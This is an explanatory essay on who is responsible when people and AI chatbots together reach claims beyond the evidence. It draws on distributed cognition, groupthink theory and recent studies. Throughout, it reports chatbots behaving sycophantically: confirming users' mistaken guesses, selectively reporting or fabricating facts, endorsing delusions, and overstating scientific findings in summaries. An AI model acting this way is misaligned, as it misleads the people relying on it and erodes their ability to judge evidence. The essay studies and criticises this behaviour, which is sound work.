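# Where responsibility for errors lies in human–AI reasoning systems

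## What does it mean to treat a person and an AI as one reasoning system?

A human–AI reasoning system is a group of one or more people and one or more AI models that uses its records and procedures to produce a conclusion. A doctor and a chatbot working through a diagnosis together form a small one. A larger one might include several analysts, the files they use, a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies) that drafts their report, and the manager who signs it. Such groups often do good work, but they can also reach a claim that goes beyond the evidence and that neither the people nor the model would have made alone. It is then hard to say whose error it was.

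### Overclaims and the senses of "responsible"

An overclaim is a claim whose wording, scope or confidence goes beyond its evidence. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, contrasts supported claims with the stronger ones that people mistake them for. Suppose an AI system proposes an existing drug for a new use, and a few laboratory tests come out well. The evidence then supports calling the drug a promising candidate under the conditions of those tests, but not a clinically validated therapy. Li calls the shift from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift".

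In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe overclaims as "rarely outright false". They had language models score more than 10,000 claims from machine-learning papers from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). A scale is useful because overclaiming comes in degrees and careful readers can disagree about where it begins. When two PhD-level evaluators rated 30 of the claims, their ratings matched the automatic scores well but not perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.62, where 1 would be complete agreement.

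The word "responsible" has several senses, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. One is causal responsibility, which means having contributed to an outcome. Under their test, something contributed if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose an analyst's vague note, a model's rewording and a manager's hurried signature were together enough to send the words "clinically validated" to a hospital, but no two of them would have been. Then all three are causes, and the test does not rank them.

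To be morally responsible for an outcome, an actor must have been a cause of it, able to choose otherwise and able to foresee what would follow. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or to paying compensation, and its conditions depend on the branch of law. In common-law countries, a defendant is liable for negligence only if they owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused a harm that the duty was there to prevent.

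Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for moral and legal responsibility. The law has at least one exception. Vicarious responsibility, typically an employer's liability for an employee's wrong, can fall on someone who did nothing to cause the outcome (*What's my role?*, 2024). An AI can be a cause, but Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot be morally or legally responsible, since no legal system recognises it as a person and, in their view, it cannot choose to act differently.

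### How a cockpit "remembers"

Researchers studied people and their equipment as one unit before chatbots existed. One approach, distributed cognition, studies thinking as a process spread over people, tools and records. Its best-known short example is *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) by Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who had flown as an observer on more than 100 airline flights. Hutchins asked the same questions about the cockpit that a psychologist asks about a person, namely how it represents information and what happens to those representations. Most of a cockpit's representations are in plain view, which is a large advantage for anyone studying them.

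The task is to remember a few speeds. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so as the aircraft slows to land, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps in stages to keep enough lift. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, so the crew cannot memorise one set of speeds for every flight.

On the jet that Hutchins describes, the crew starts the work 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight, 121,600 pounds in the illustration, from a display on the fuel panel. That pilot then turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet of speed cards, which usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot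 posts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot sets the speed bugs, small markers that slide around the rim of the airspeed dial, to the speeds on the card. The pilot flying repeats the numbers back. On the final approach, both pilots follow a checklist item to compare their own dial with the other pilot's and with the card, and confirm aloud that the markers are set and cross-checked.

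After that, neither pilot has to keep the numbers in mind. The needle swings towards the next marker as the aircraft slows, and when it gets near, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting. Instead of recalling a number, reading a dial and comparing the two, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to the marker. Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because they don't improve the pilots' memories. He describes them as "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

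By now the speeds are on the card, on two dials, in what the pilots have said and, to some unknown extent, in both pilots' memories. These copies let the crew catch copying errors. If one pilot swaps two digits while setting a marker, that dial differs from the other dial and from the card. But if the pilot opened the booklet at a weight 10,000 pounds too low, both dials match the wrong card, and both pilots can honestly report a good cross-check. To catch that mistake, the crew needs a record that doesn't come from the card, such as the weight display. Each card shows the weight it is meant for and normally sits a few inches below the display, so anyone who looks at both can see that the weights do not match.

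Hutchins took the procedure from an airline's operations manual and calls the account "somewhat stylized". It explains how the checks can work but gives no figure for how often they catch a wrong card.

### Error as a symptom

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods reached a similar unit of analysis by studying accidents and badly designed control rooms. From 1983 they argued for treating operators and their machines as a single joint cognitive system. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, a review of their two later books, reports that they characterise such a system by "co-agency rather than interaction". The analyst focuses more on what the people and the machine do together than on the exchanges between them.

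Treating a person and an AI as one reasoning system changes how an investigator interprets a mistake. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue that an erroneous action is "a symptom, not a cause", and should start an inquiry rather than end it. They give the example of the astronomer Maskelyne, who dismissed an assistant in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers differed widely when using the methods of the day, which required them to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with the sight of a hairline in a telescope. Better methods and instruments would therefore have helped more than a better assistant.

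In their modern example, which is less clear-cut, mechanics at Eastern Air Lines fitted engine parts called chip detectors without the necessary O-ring seals. Somebody else had usually put the seals on already but did not initial the work card, so in effect nobody was responsible for checking them. This time the mechanics had to get the parts from supply, where they came without seals, and fit them by feel in poor light. The US aviation regulator had looked at eight earlier incidents with these parts and blamed the individual mechanics. The case is close to an unowned error, one that no single participant had the task, the information and the authority to catch.

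The designers and managers are not necessarily to blame instead. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable in which they are accused and defend themselves by citing deadlines, budgets and the unfairness of hindsight, and their accusers have no good reply.

### When one component is a language model

*From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) argues that a language model belongs in the same kind of analysis as a speed card because, even without goals or intentions, it shapes a person's reasoning, as charts and instruments do. On this view, the proper thing to study is the person and model as a pair, which can drift or settle on an answer too early. But a speed card mostly just holds information, while a model converses, produces new evidence on request, and adapts to the user. These differences matter a good deal for overclaims.

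A card shows the same numbers to everyone, whereas a model in conversation composes each reply afresh and can make a claim stronger or weaker in the process. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a small test in which two models received suitably cautious scientific paragraphs, the underlying data, and instructions to make the text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". This request for better prose changed the content in all 45 cases, with each revision going beyond the evidence, for example by dropping hedges or adding superlatives. The paragraphs were artificial and one of the models, gpt-4o-mini, is old, so the test doesn't show how often current systems do this.

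Chat is also a poor place to store information. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) describes it as "a transient stream" that does little to relieve a user's memory. Speech in a cockpit is just as fleeting, but the pilots mark what they say on the dials. A chat transcript does survive, but it leaves a caveat from twenty messages ago far from the final claim, whereas the speed card in the cockpit sits next to the weight display.

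A pilot who doubts the card can look at the fuel panel, but a person who doubts a model's claim will often ask the model, which can supply another argument, a summary of the literature or a worked calculation within seconds. If this comes from the same model working from the same conversation, it is closer to another copy of the card than to a second reading of the weight, though it can feel like a second reading. The check is better when the model runs a real test, retrieves a document that the person can open or submits a proof to a checking program, because then something outside the conversation can contradict both the person and the model.

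Finally, a model's answers vary with the person asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes clear that warmth and genuine agreement are not sycophancy on their own. One variety, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls "certainty matching", leads directly to overclaims because the model's confidence follows the user's apparent certainty instead of the evidence. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently go along with a user's inaccurate suggestion and compound the error over later turns. In a cockpit, the equivalent would be a speed card whose numbers moved towards whatever the pilot had already set on the dial, so that the cross-check always succeeded but never caught an error.

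### Does the system need a mind of its own?

Talk of a cockpit that remembers, or of a person and a chatbot that reason as one, invites an obvious objection. The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised it in 1998 against *Cognition in the Wild*, the book in which Hutchins applied the same approach to navigation on a US Navy ship. The crew there take bearings on three landmarks and draw the lines on a chart, and the ship lies somewhere in the small triangle that the lines enclose. For Hutchins the chart is part of how the ship, as a system, represents its position. For Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, it is just something that the quartermaster looks at. He finds nothing in the book that resembles a representation which "can't be localized to a single person". Brains are different, he says, because nobody can assign an idea to a particular neuron, and so one has to describe the whole.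 A navigation team may be no more than several ordinary minds in a helpful environment, with a hard job cut up into easy ones. (The book's simulations of communicating networks do not, in his view, help the argument.)

Shalizi's objection fits the cockpit fairly well, though Shalizi was not writing about it. According to Hutchins, the regions between the markers have no permanent labels, and a pilot has to supply their meaning when looking at the dial. The objection also fits a person and a chatbot. The overclaim is in the text, and perhaps in the person's beliefs, and we don't seem to need a third believer made up of the two to explain it.

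Shalizi grants that this does not make Hutchins "necessarily wrong", and much of the approach survives even if the objection is right. Whether anyone notices a wrong speed card depends partly on the card hanging just below the weight display, which even a complete account of both pilots' memories would leave out. This is reason enough to analyse the cockpit as a unit. In *Distributed Cognition* (2000), Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh treat the system's boundary as the investigator's choice and accept that the individual is sometimes exactly the right unit. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), which extends the approach to delusions that people develop with chatbots, treats distribution as a matter of degree. Similarly, on Bade's account, Hollnagel and Woods ascribe a purpose to a joint system because the description is useful, and add that it is often simply the purpose of the humans in it.

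Analyzing a person and an AI as one system can be useful, but it does not by itself make the system something that can be held responsible for an error. Porter and colleagues assign moral and legal responsibility only to individual people and to institutions such as companies, and mention human–AI teams only as a category that could be added later. An account of how a person and a model together produced an overclaim could therefore fully explain its cause and still leave open which people or institutions, if any, deserve blame or owe compensation.

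## How do a person and an AI arrive together at an overclaim?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicion will often get examples that fit it. If they count those examples as fresh evidence, their confidence grows although they have learned little about the world. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats this as a sampling problem and shows that it can mislead even a person who reasons well.

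### Examples that come from the user's own guess

Their imaginary user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The user starts with a little evidence, picks a hypothesis that seems likely, and tells it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and reply with examples of how the world really is. After enough of those, the user would settle on whichever hypothesis predicts them best, which is the true one if the user is considering it at all. A sycophantic chatbot instead produces the examples one would expect if the guess were right. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as independent of what they said.

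Suppose that many users start with the same beliefs. Write p(h) for their belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) for the probability of an example d if h is true. After a user sees d, Bayes' rule gives their new belief in h as

p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)

where p(d) is how likely the users thought the example was, taking all the hypotheses together. The share of users who state each hypothesis equals their belief in it, and the chatbot draws each user's example from the hypothesis that this user stated. Over the whole group, an example d therefore turns up exactly as often as the users expected, with frequency p(d). The average of the new beliefs is

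Σ p(d) × [p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h) × Σ p(d|h) = p(h)

because p(d) cancels, and the probabilities of all the possible examples under h add up to 1. The group's average belief in every hypothesis, including the true one, stays where it began. The next round starts from the same average, so the argument repeats.

In a made-up case, a hundred users think hypotheses A and B equally likely, and a certain kind of example turns up three times in five if A is true and twice in five if B is. Fifty users say A and fifty say B. After one example from the sycophantic chatbot, belief in A averages 52% among those who said A and 48% among those who said B, so the average for the whole group is still 50%. If A is true, an unbiased chatbot would have moved both halves to 52% on average. Over further rounds, a user who keeps stating the same hypothesis keeps getting examples of it, and approaches certainty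 about a hypothesis they chose from the initial evidence alone.

The argument holds even without confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The user's only mistake is about where the examples come from. Two pilots who compare their dials are in much the same position if both have copied the wrong speed card.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

To test the idea on people, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 participants online for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. It is easy to guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by 2", and a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot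 running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The five groups differed in the chatbot's instructions, and four of them compare as follows.

| Sequences the participants got | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
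| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which numbers to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. It raised confidence by only 5.4 points, but confidence fell in the random group, where people kept seeing sequences that contradicted their guesses. Most of them never found the rule, but they learned that they didn't know it. The default chatbot didn't have to say anything false to have its effect, since its sequences were valid examples of the true rule.

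One weakness is that the comparison between the default and random groups was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. Another is that a difference they did predict, in the share of participants who found the rule when sequences were chosen to fit their guess rather than break it, was too small to rule out chance. Also, 16.1% of participants in the random group gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. The missing ratings can't explain much of the random group's fall in confidence, because the average would still have fallen by about 48 points if all those participants had kept their original confidence.

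A bigger limitation is that nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot. Wason's participants misled themselves in 1960 by proposing only number triples that fitted their guesses. So the experiment is better evidence that the chatbot failed to correct people's errors than that it caused them. The puzzle also took about five minutes, with little at stake, and came with a random list of true examples, which people with real questions don't have.

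### A hundred rounds of agreement

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a longer conversation. "Delusional spiralling" means that extended chats leave people dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs. In the model, a user and a chatbot discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts out giving each answer a 50% probability. Each round has four steps.

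1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability that matches their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The bot privately collects two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot chooses a reply. In an impartial round it reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion that the user has just voiced, even if that means making something up.
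4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The bot does not promote an opinion of its own. The researchers varied π, the probability that a round is sycophantic, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each value, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each and counted the users who at any point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

A user who starts at even odds needs only 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones to pass that 99% threshold. A fact is one and a half times as likely to point towards a view if the view is true as if it is false (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 and each opposing fact divides them by the same amount. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1. A surplus of 11 supporting facts raises even odds to about 86 to 1, and a surplus of 12 raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

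In the first simulations, the user is naive and assumes that the bot is always impartial. When the bot is impartial, hardly any users become certain of the falsehood. The share who do is significantly higher when one round in ten is sycophantic, and it reaches one half when every round is. At that point the bot's replies carry no information about the world, and the opinions that users happen to voice early on determine what they end up believing. The average belief remains 50%, as in Batista and Griffiths' derivation, but hardly any individual user is still undecided. A bot that makes things up without regard to the user's opinion also misleads some users, but significantly fewer at every rate of fabrication, so false statements are only part of the problem.

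A bot limited to true statements does less damage, but it can still mislead the user by choosing which truth to report. When the user voices the false view, an impartial bot replies with a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A selective bot has two facts to choose from, so it can support the false view unless both point to the truth. Both do in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds, and the bot supports the false view in the other 64%. By the same reasoning, when the user voices the true view, a selective bot supports it 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an impartial bot.

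Selection therefore helps users who lean towards the truth and harms those who lean away from it. With these figures, once a user's belief in the truth drops below about 29%, the average reply pushes them further away. An undecided user reaches that point as soon as misleading facts outnumber accurate ones by three. With no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of naive users will at some point be 99% sure of the falsehood if the bot always selects in this way, compared with under 1% if the bot is impartial.

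Chandra and colleagues also model an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often, while also trying to answer the original question. Such users do much better. With a bot that can fabricate, they are significantly worse off than with an impartial one only when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the sycophancy becomes easy to spot, and users discount what they hear. But when the bot is truthful and selective, the risk to informed users stays above the baseline when π is 0.2 or higher, and they fare worse than with a bot that fabricates. The researchers suspect that selection is harder to detect. Suspicion doesn't always protect real people either. Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery with a chatbot's help, began to suspect sycophancy but carried on regardless.

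Chandra and colleagues put π, the rate of sycophancy, at 50% to 70% for real chatbots, based on tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. That may be too high for the cases that matter. Batista and Griffiths report that the models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. Even so, the naive user in the simulations is at some extra risk when π is as low as 10%.

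The model leaves out most of what might keep a user from a false belief. Real people can open a textbook, ask a colleague or run a test. They often start with knowledge that puts them well away from 50%, and all the rates are lower for people who start nearer the truth. They can also get bored and leave. On the other hand, they don't follow Bayes' rule, and no one tells them exactly how strong each piece of evidence is. The simulations show that careful reasoning is not enough protection when all the evidence passes through an agreeable source, but they can't be used to estimate how many real people will be misled.

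### Students, quarrels and chat logs

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mostly consistent with these models, though it tests them only indirectly. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction programs. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that validated mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students on average closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

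The students put mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar extent, so the difference came from the replies. But the replies led to wasted work only when a student had a wrong idea and the chatbot went along with it. In separate tests with open-ended questions that contained no misconception, the two chatbots were about equally accurate. One student got irrelevant code that seemed to confirm a wrong diagnosis, and then spent several turns trying to make the code run.

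The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The correcting chatbot moved their confidence towards the right answers and the agreeable one did not, though the number of right answers hardly differed. Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy, and some thought they had got poor help because they had asked poor questions. This matters for responsibility because the users were in a bad position to say which part of the system had failed.

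The study was small, with 10 to 15 minutes for each program. Bo and colleagues also gave both chatbots help that ordinary chatbots lack, using another model that had seen the solutions to identify each student's misconceptions and pass them on. Without this help, a chatbot might fail to correct a student because it made the same mistake.

The largest experiments concern quarrels, where the overclaim is "I was in the right". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared how often 11 language models and humans approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where the forum's members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

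Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. Those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to make amends. The effects were larger, up to 62% and 28%, when participants only imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Whether participants thought the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to these judgements.

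Since participants heard either approval or disapproval, the experiments cannot show how much of the gap comes from approval inflating people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. This suggests that having a chatbot withhold its opinions may not make it harmless.

Newer studies examine real conversations that went badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people and about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine of the 19 logs contain novel pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which seems from its message totals to use the same logs, a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the messages far better than one in which the chatbot had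 no effect on the person. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the humans in 15.3% of theirs.

This supports the idea of a loop, which is central to both theoretical models. But a better statistical fit is weaker evidence than an experiment, and a sample of 19 people with signs of delusional thinking can't show how often ordinary users get into such loops. The logged conversations were also shorter than the simulated ones, with a median of 14 messages rather than 100 rounds. There were about 250 conversations per person, so any build-up must have happened across many separate chats.

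### Amplification without flattery

A person and a machine can also enlarge an error when the machine's answers don't depend on the person's views. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people glance at sets of 12 faces and judge whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classed 65% of new sets as sad. Another 50 people did the same task, but saw the network's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers were "sad" for about 50% of the sets before they had seen any of the network's answers, and for 61% by the last block of trials.

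When people took the network's place, the final group stayed at about 51%. The difference comes partly from how a network handles inconsistent data. The network had a bias of 3% when it was trained on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards sad. When it was trained on random labels with the same tilt, it labelled every set sad, because the more common answer is the best guess when nothing else predicts the label. Human judgements are noisy, so a network trained on them can turn a slight bias into a consistent one, and consistent errors are easy for the next person to learn.

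Beliefs about AI also mattered. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when they disagreed with the network, but 11% of the time when they disagreed with another person. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a human's, bias in the last block rose only to 55%. In a separate task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement as much as a biased one distorted it, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

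The experiment used simple perceptual judgements and an image classifier rather than a chatbot that can give reasons. But it cleanly compares a chain that includes a machine with one that doesn't, so it is the best evidence in this group that a person and an AI can together reach an error that people would not have reached among themselves.

Language models can also introduce an overclaim without any hint of what the user wants to hear. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. It looked for summaries that broadened a result by dropping quantities to generalise about a whole category, changing a finding from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. One original text reported that specific weekly doses of the drug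 dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that purpose.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries experts wrote for other doctors. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude models were an exception and stayed close to the originals. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and several newer ones did worse than older ones.

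The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, though many readers would let it pass. Peters and Chin-Yee also took each original text as the standard and did not ask whether its evidence might justify the broader wording. Still, the shift in the dulaglutide summary matters, because a doctor who reads only the summary cannot tell that the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks were left out.

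A broad summary followed by a sycophantic answer could produce an overclaim, even if the user had no strong opinion at the start. A user might read in a summary that a drug is safe and effective, take this as the finding, and ask a follow-up question that assumes it. The user has now stated the broad claim as their own belief, and a sycophantic model will tend to find support for it. None of the experiments tests this combination, but there is evidence for each step.

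### How users help to train the agreement

Part of a chatbot's tendency to agree comes from how people rate its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of training, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then adjust the chatbot to make replies with high predicted scores more likely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this procedure makes a chatbot more sycophantic.

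An idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a chatbot agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies, and that agreeing replies score one point more than correcting ones. With β at 1, training multiplies the weight of agreement by about 2.7 relative to correction, and its share rises from 20% to about 40%. If the chatbot had never agreed with the belief, training would leave that share at zero. The effect is therefore strongest where the chatbot's replies are mixed, and it disappears where the chatbot always gives the same answer whatever the user thinks.

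Shapira and colleagues tested whether several public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. They added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to each question and compared the scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. For the rest, correction scored higher, and choosing replies by their score made the chatbot less sycophantic. So human ratings do not always favour flattery, but the chatbot was more sycophantic overall after the full procedure than before it.

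Raters may prefer an agreeing reply because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistake and the reply looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. That situation fits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot app fairly well. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues recount that the company blamed a new training signal based on those buttons for weakening the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

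Such buttons are likely to record a preference for affirmation. In the quarrel experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They were also more inclined to return to the affirming chatbot, even though it had left them less willing to make amends. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

Ratings are one source of the problem, and training a model to sound warm can be another. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares existing language models with versions that the researchers trained to sound warmer. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, they asked both versions each question with and without a user's wrong guess attached, and counted as sycophantic only the answers that changed because of the guess. A company might want a warm tone for good reasons and get more agreement with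 false beliefs as a side effect.

Users therefore help cause a fault that they or other users later encounter. Each user contributes only a little, without knowing what the chatbot will learn from a rating. The developer decides whether ratings count as a reward and how much weight they get, and only the developer can see the combined effect of millions of ratings.

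## Does groupthink explain agreement between people and AI?

The psychologist Irving Janis blamed groupthink for many of the bad decisions made by committees of capable people. He used the term for a group's drive towards agreement that overrides realistic appraisal of alternatives. If a person and a chatbot count as a group of two, his theory might explain why they agree too readily.

### Janis's theory

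Janis set out the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in *Groupthink* (1982), mainly by comparing American policy decisions that went badly with a few that went well. The central condition is cohesion, which means that members value the group and want to stay in it. Janis thought cohesion was dangerous only when the group is cut off from outside advice, its leader pushes a favoured option, it has no methodical way of weighing evidence, or its members have similar backgrounds and outlooks. Stress increases the danger, especially if nobody expects to find a better option than the leader's. So does a recent failure or a moral dilemma that has shaken the members' confidence.

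Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings together and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their own doubts quiet, take silence for unanimous agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the leader and the group from unwelcome information.

Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and within three days Castro's army had killed or captured nearly all of them. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed, among other things, that if the landing failed the men could escape to the Escambray Mountains and fight on as guerrillas. The mountains were about 80 miles away across swamp and jungle, which the advisers could have seen on any good map. Arthur Schlesinger,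 a historian on the White House staff, put his objections to Kennedy in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him that the decision was made and it was time to help. Janis treats Schlesinger's silence as self-censorship and Robert Kennedy as a mindguard.

Most of the remedies Janis proposed are changes in procedure. Leaders should ask every member for objections and keep their own preference to themselves at the start. Separate groups should work on the same question, members should discuss it with trusted colleagues outside the group, and invited experts from outside should challenge the plan. Someone should play devil's advocate at each meeting, an idea that later experiments on assigned dissent test directly. After reaching a provisional agreement, the group should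 hold a "second-chance" meeting to air any remaining doubts. Janis thought Kennedy had used several of these methods in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with largely the same advisers and a much better result.

### How the theory fared in tests

Janis knew how each decision had turned out when he chose to study it. Someone who already knows that a decision failed can probably find silence and misplaced confidence in the records of almost any meeting. When Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision in 1998 using newly released documents, he concluded that political calculation explained more of Kennedy's decision, and groupthink less, than Janis had believed.

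James Esser reviewed the historical case studies and laboratory experiments on groupthink in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998). Cohesion is central to the theory, but cohesive groups did not reliably make worse decisions than others. The evidence gave more support to the theory's claims about faults of leadership and procedure. Groups whose leader promoted a solution early tended to consider fewer options and discuss less of the information they had. Despite the title, Esser defended the theory mostly for the research it had provoked, and he described many of the ideas that grew out of it as still untested.

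Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*. Studies had rarely found the whole pattern that Janis predicted, from the conditions through the symptoms to the bad decision. In their version of the theory, groupthink is a group's effort to protect its positive self-image against a threat. In their experiments, groups that were both cohesive and under threat made worse decisions, but did better if they had a ready-made excuse for failing.

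Robert Baron objected in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) that the symptoms of groupthink are more common than the theory predicts. Conformity, self-censorship and drift towards extreme positions occur in ordinary groups that face no crisis and whose members barely know each other. Baron suggested that people need only identify with the group to some extent, sense that it has a preferred view, and doubt that they could work out the answer alone.

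Some of what looks like groupthink may arise without social pressure. Groups often hold a more extreme view after a discussion than their members held before it, and *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* (Hahn, 2023) explains how this can happen among perfectly rational people. Suppose some neighbours each suspect, from the evidence they have seen, that a bear damaged their gardens. When they share their evidence, most of what is new to each of them will also point to the bear, so they all have good reason to become more confident, and do.

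Agreement justifies more confidence only when it reflects new evidence. If three neighbours all heard about one paw print from the same person, and each treats the three reports as separate evidence, the group's extra confidence is unjustified. Similarly, a chatbot's argument that merely reworks the user's own message adds no new evidence.

### A person and a chatbot as a group of two

Several of Janis's conditions fit a chat fairly well. Insulation applies because a private conversation usually has no third person in it. A user who states a view before asking for an opinion plays a role similar to that of a directive leader. A chat also has no agenda and no rule that anyone must list the alternatives. Similarity of outlook may apply in part, if the user has read much of the material the model learned from. Stress can affect the user, but there is no good reason to think it affects a model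 as it affected Kennedy's advisers.

The symptoms are more mixed.

| Janis's symptom | One person working with a model |
|---|---|
| Feeling of invulnerability | Possible in the user, whose confidence can rise without good evidence |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Possible in the user, for example in a quarrel where the model takes their side |
| Explaining away warnings | Carries over, since either of them can supply the explanation |
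| Stereotypes of opponents | Only where there are opponents |
| Self-censorship | The model may leave out a correction, but not for Schlesinger's reasons |
| Apparent unanimity | Carries over, although one of the two voices may be an echo |
| Pressure on dissenters | The user can object until the model gives way, but has no membership to threaten |
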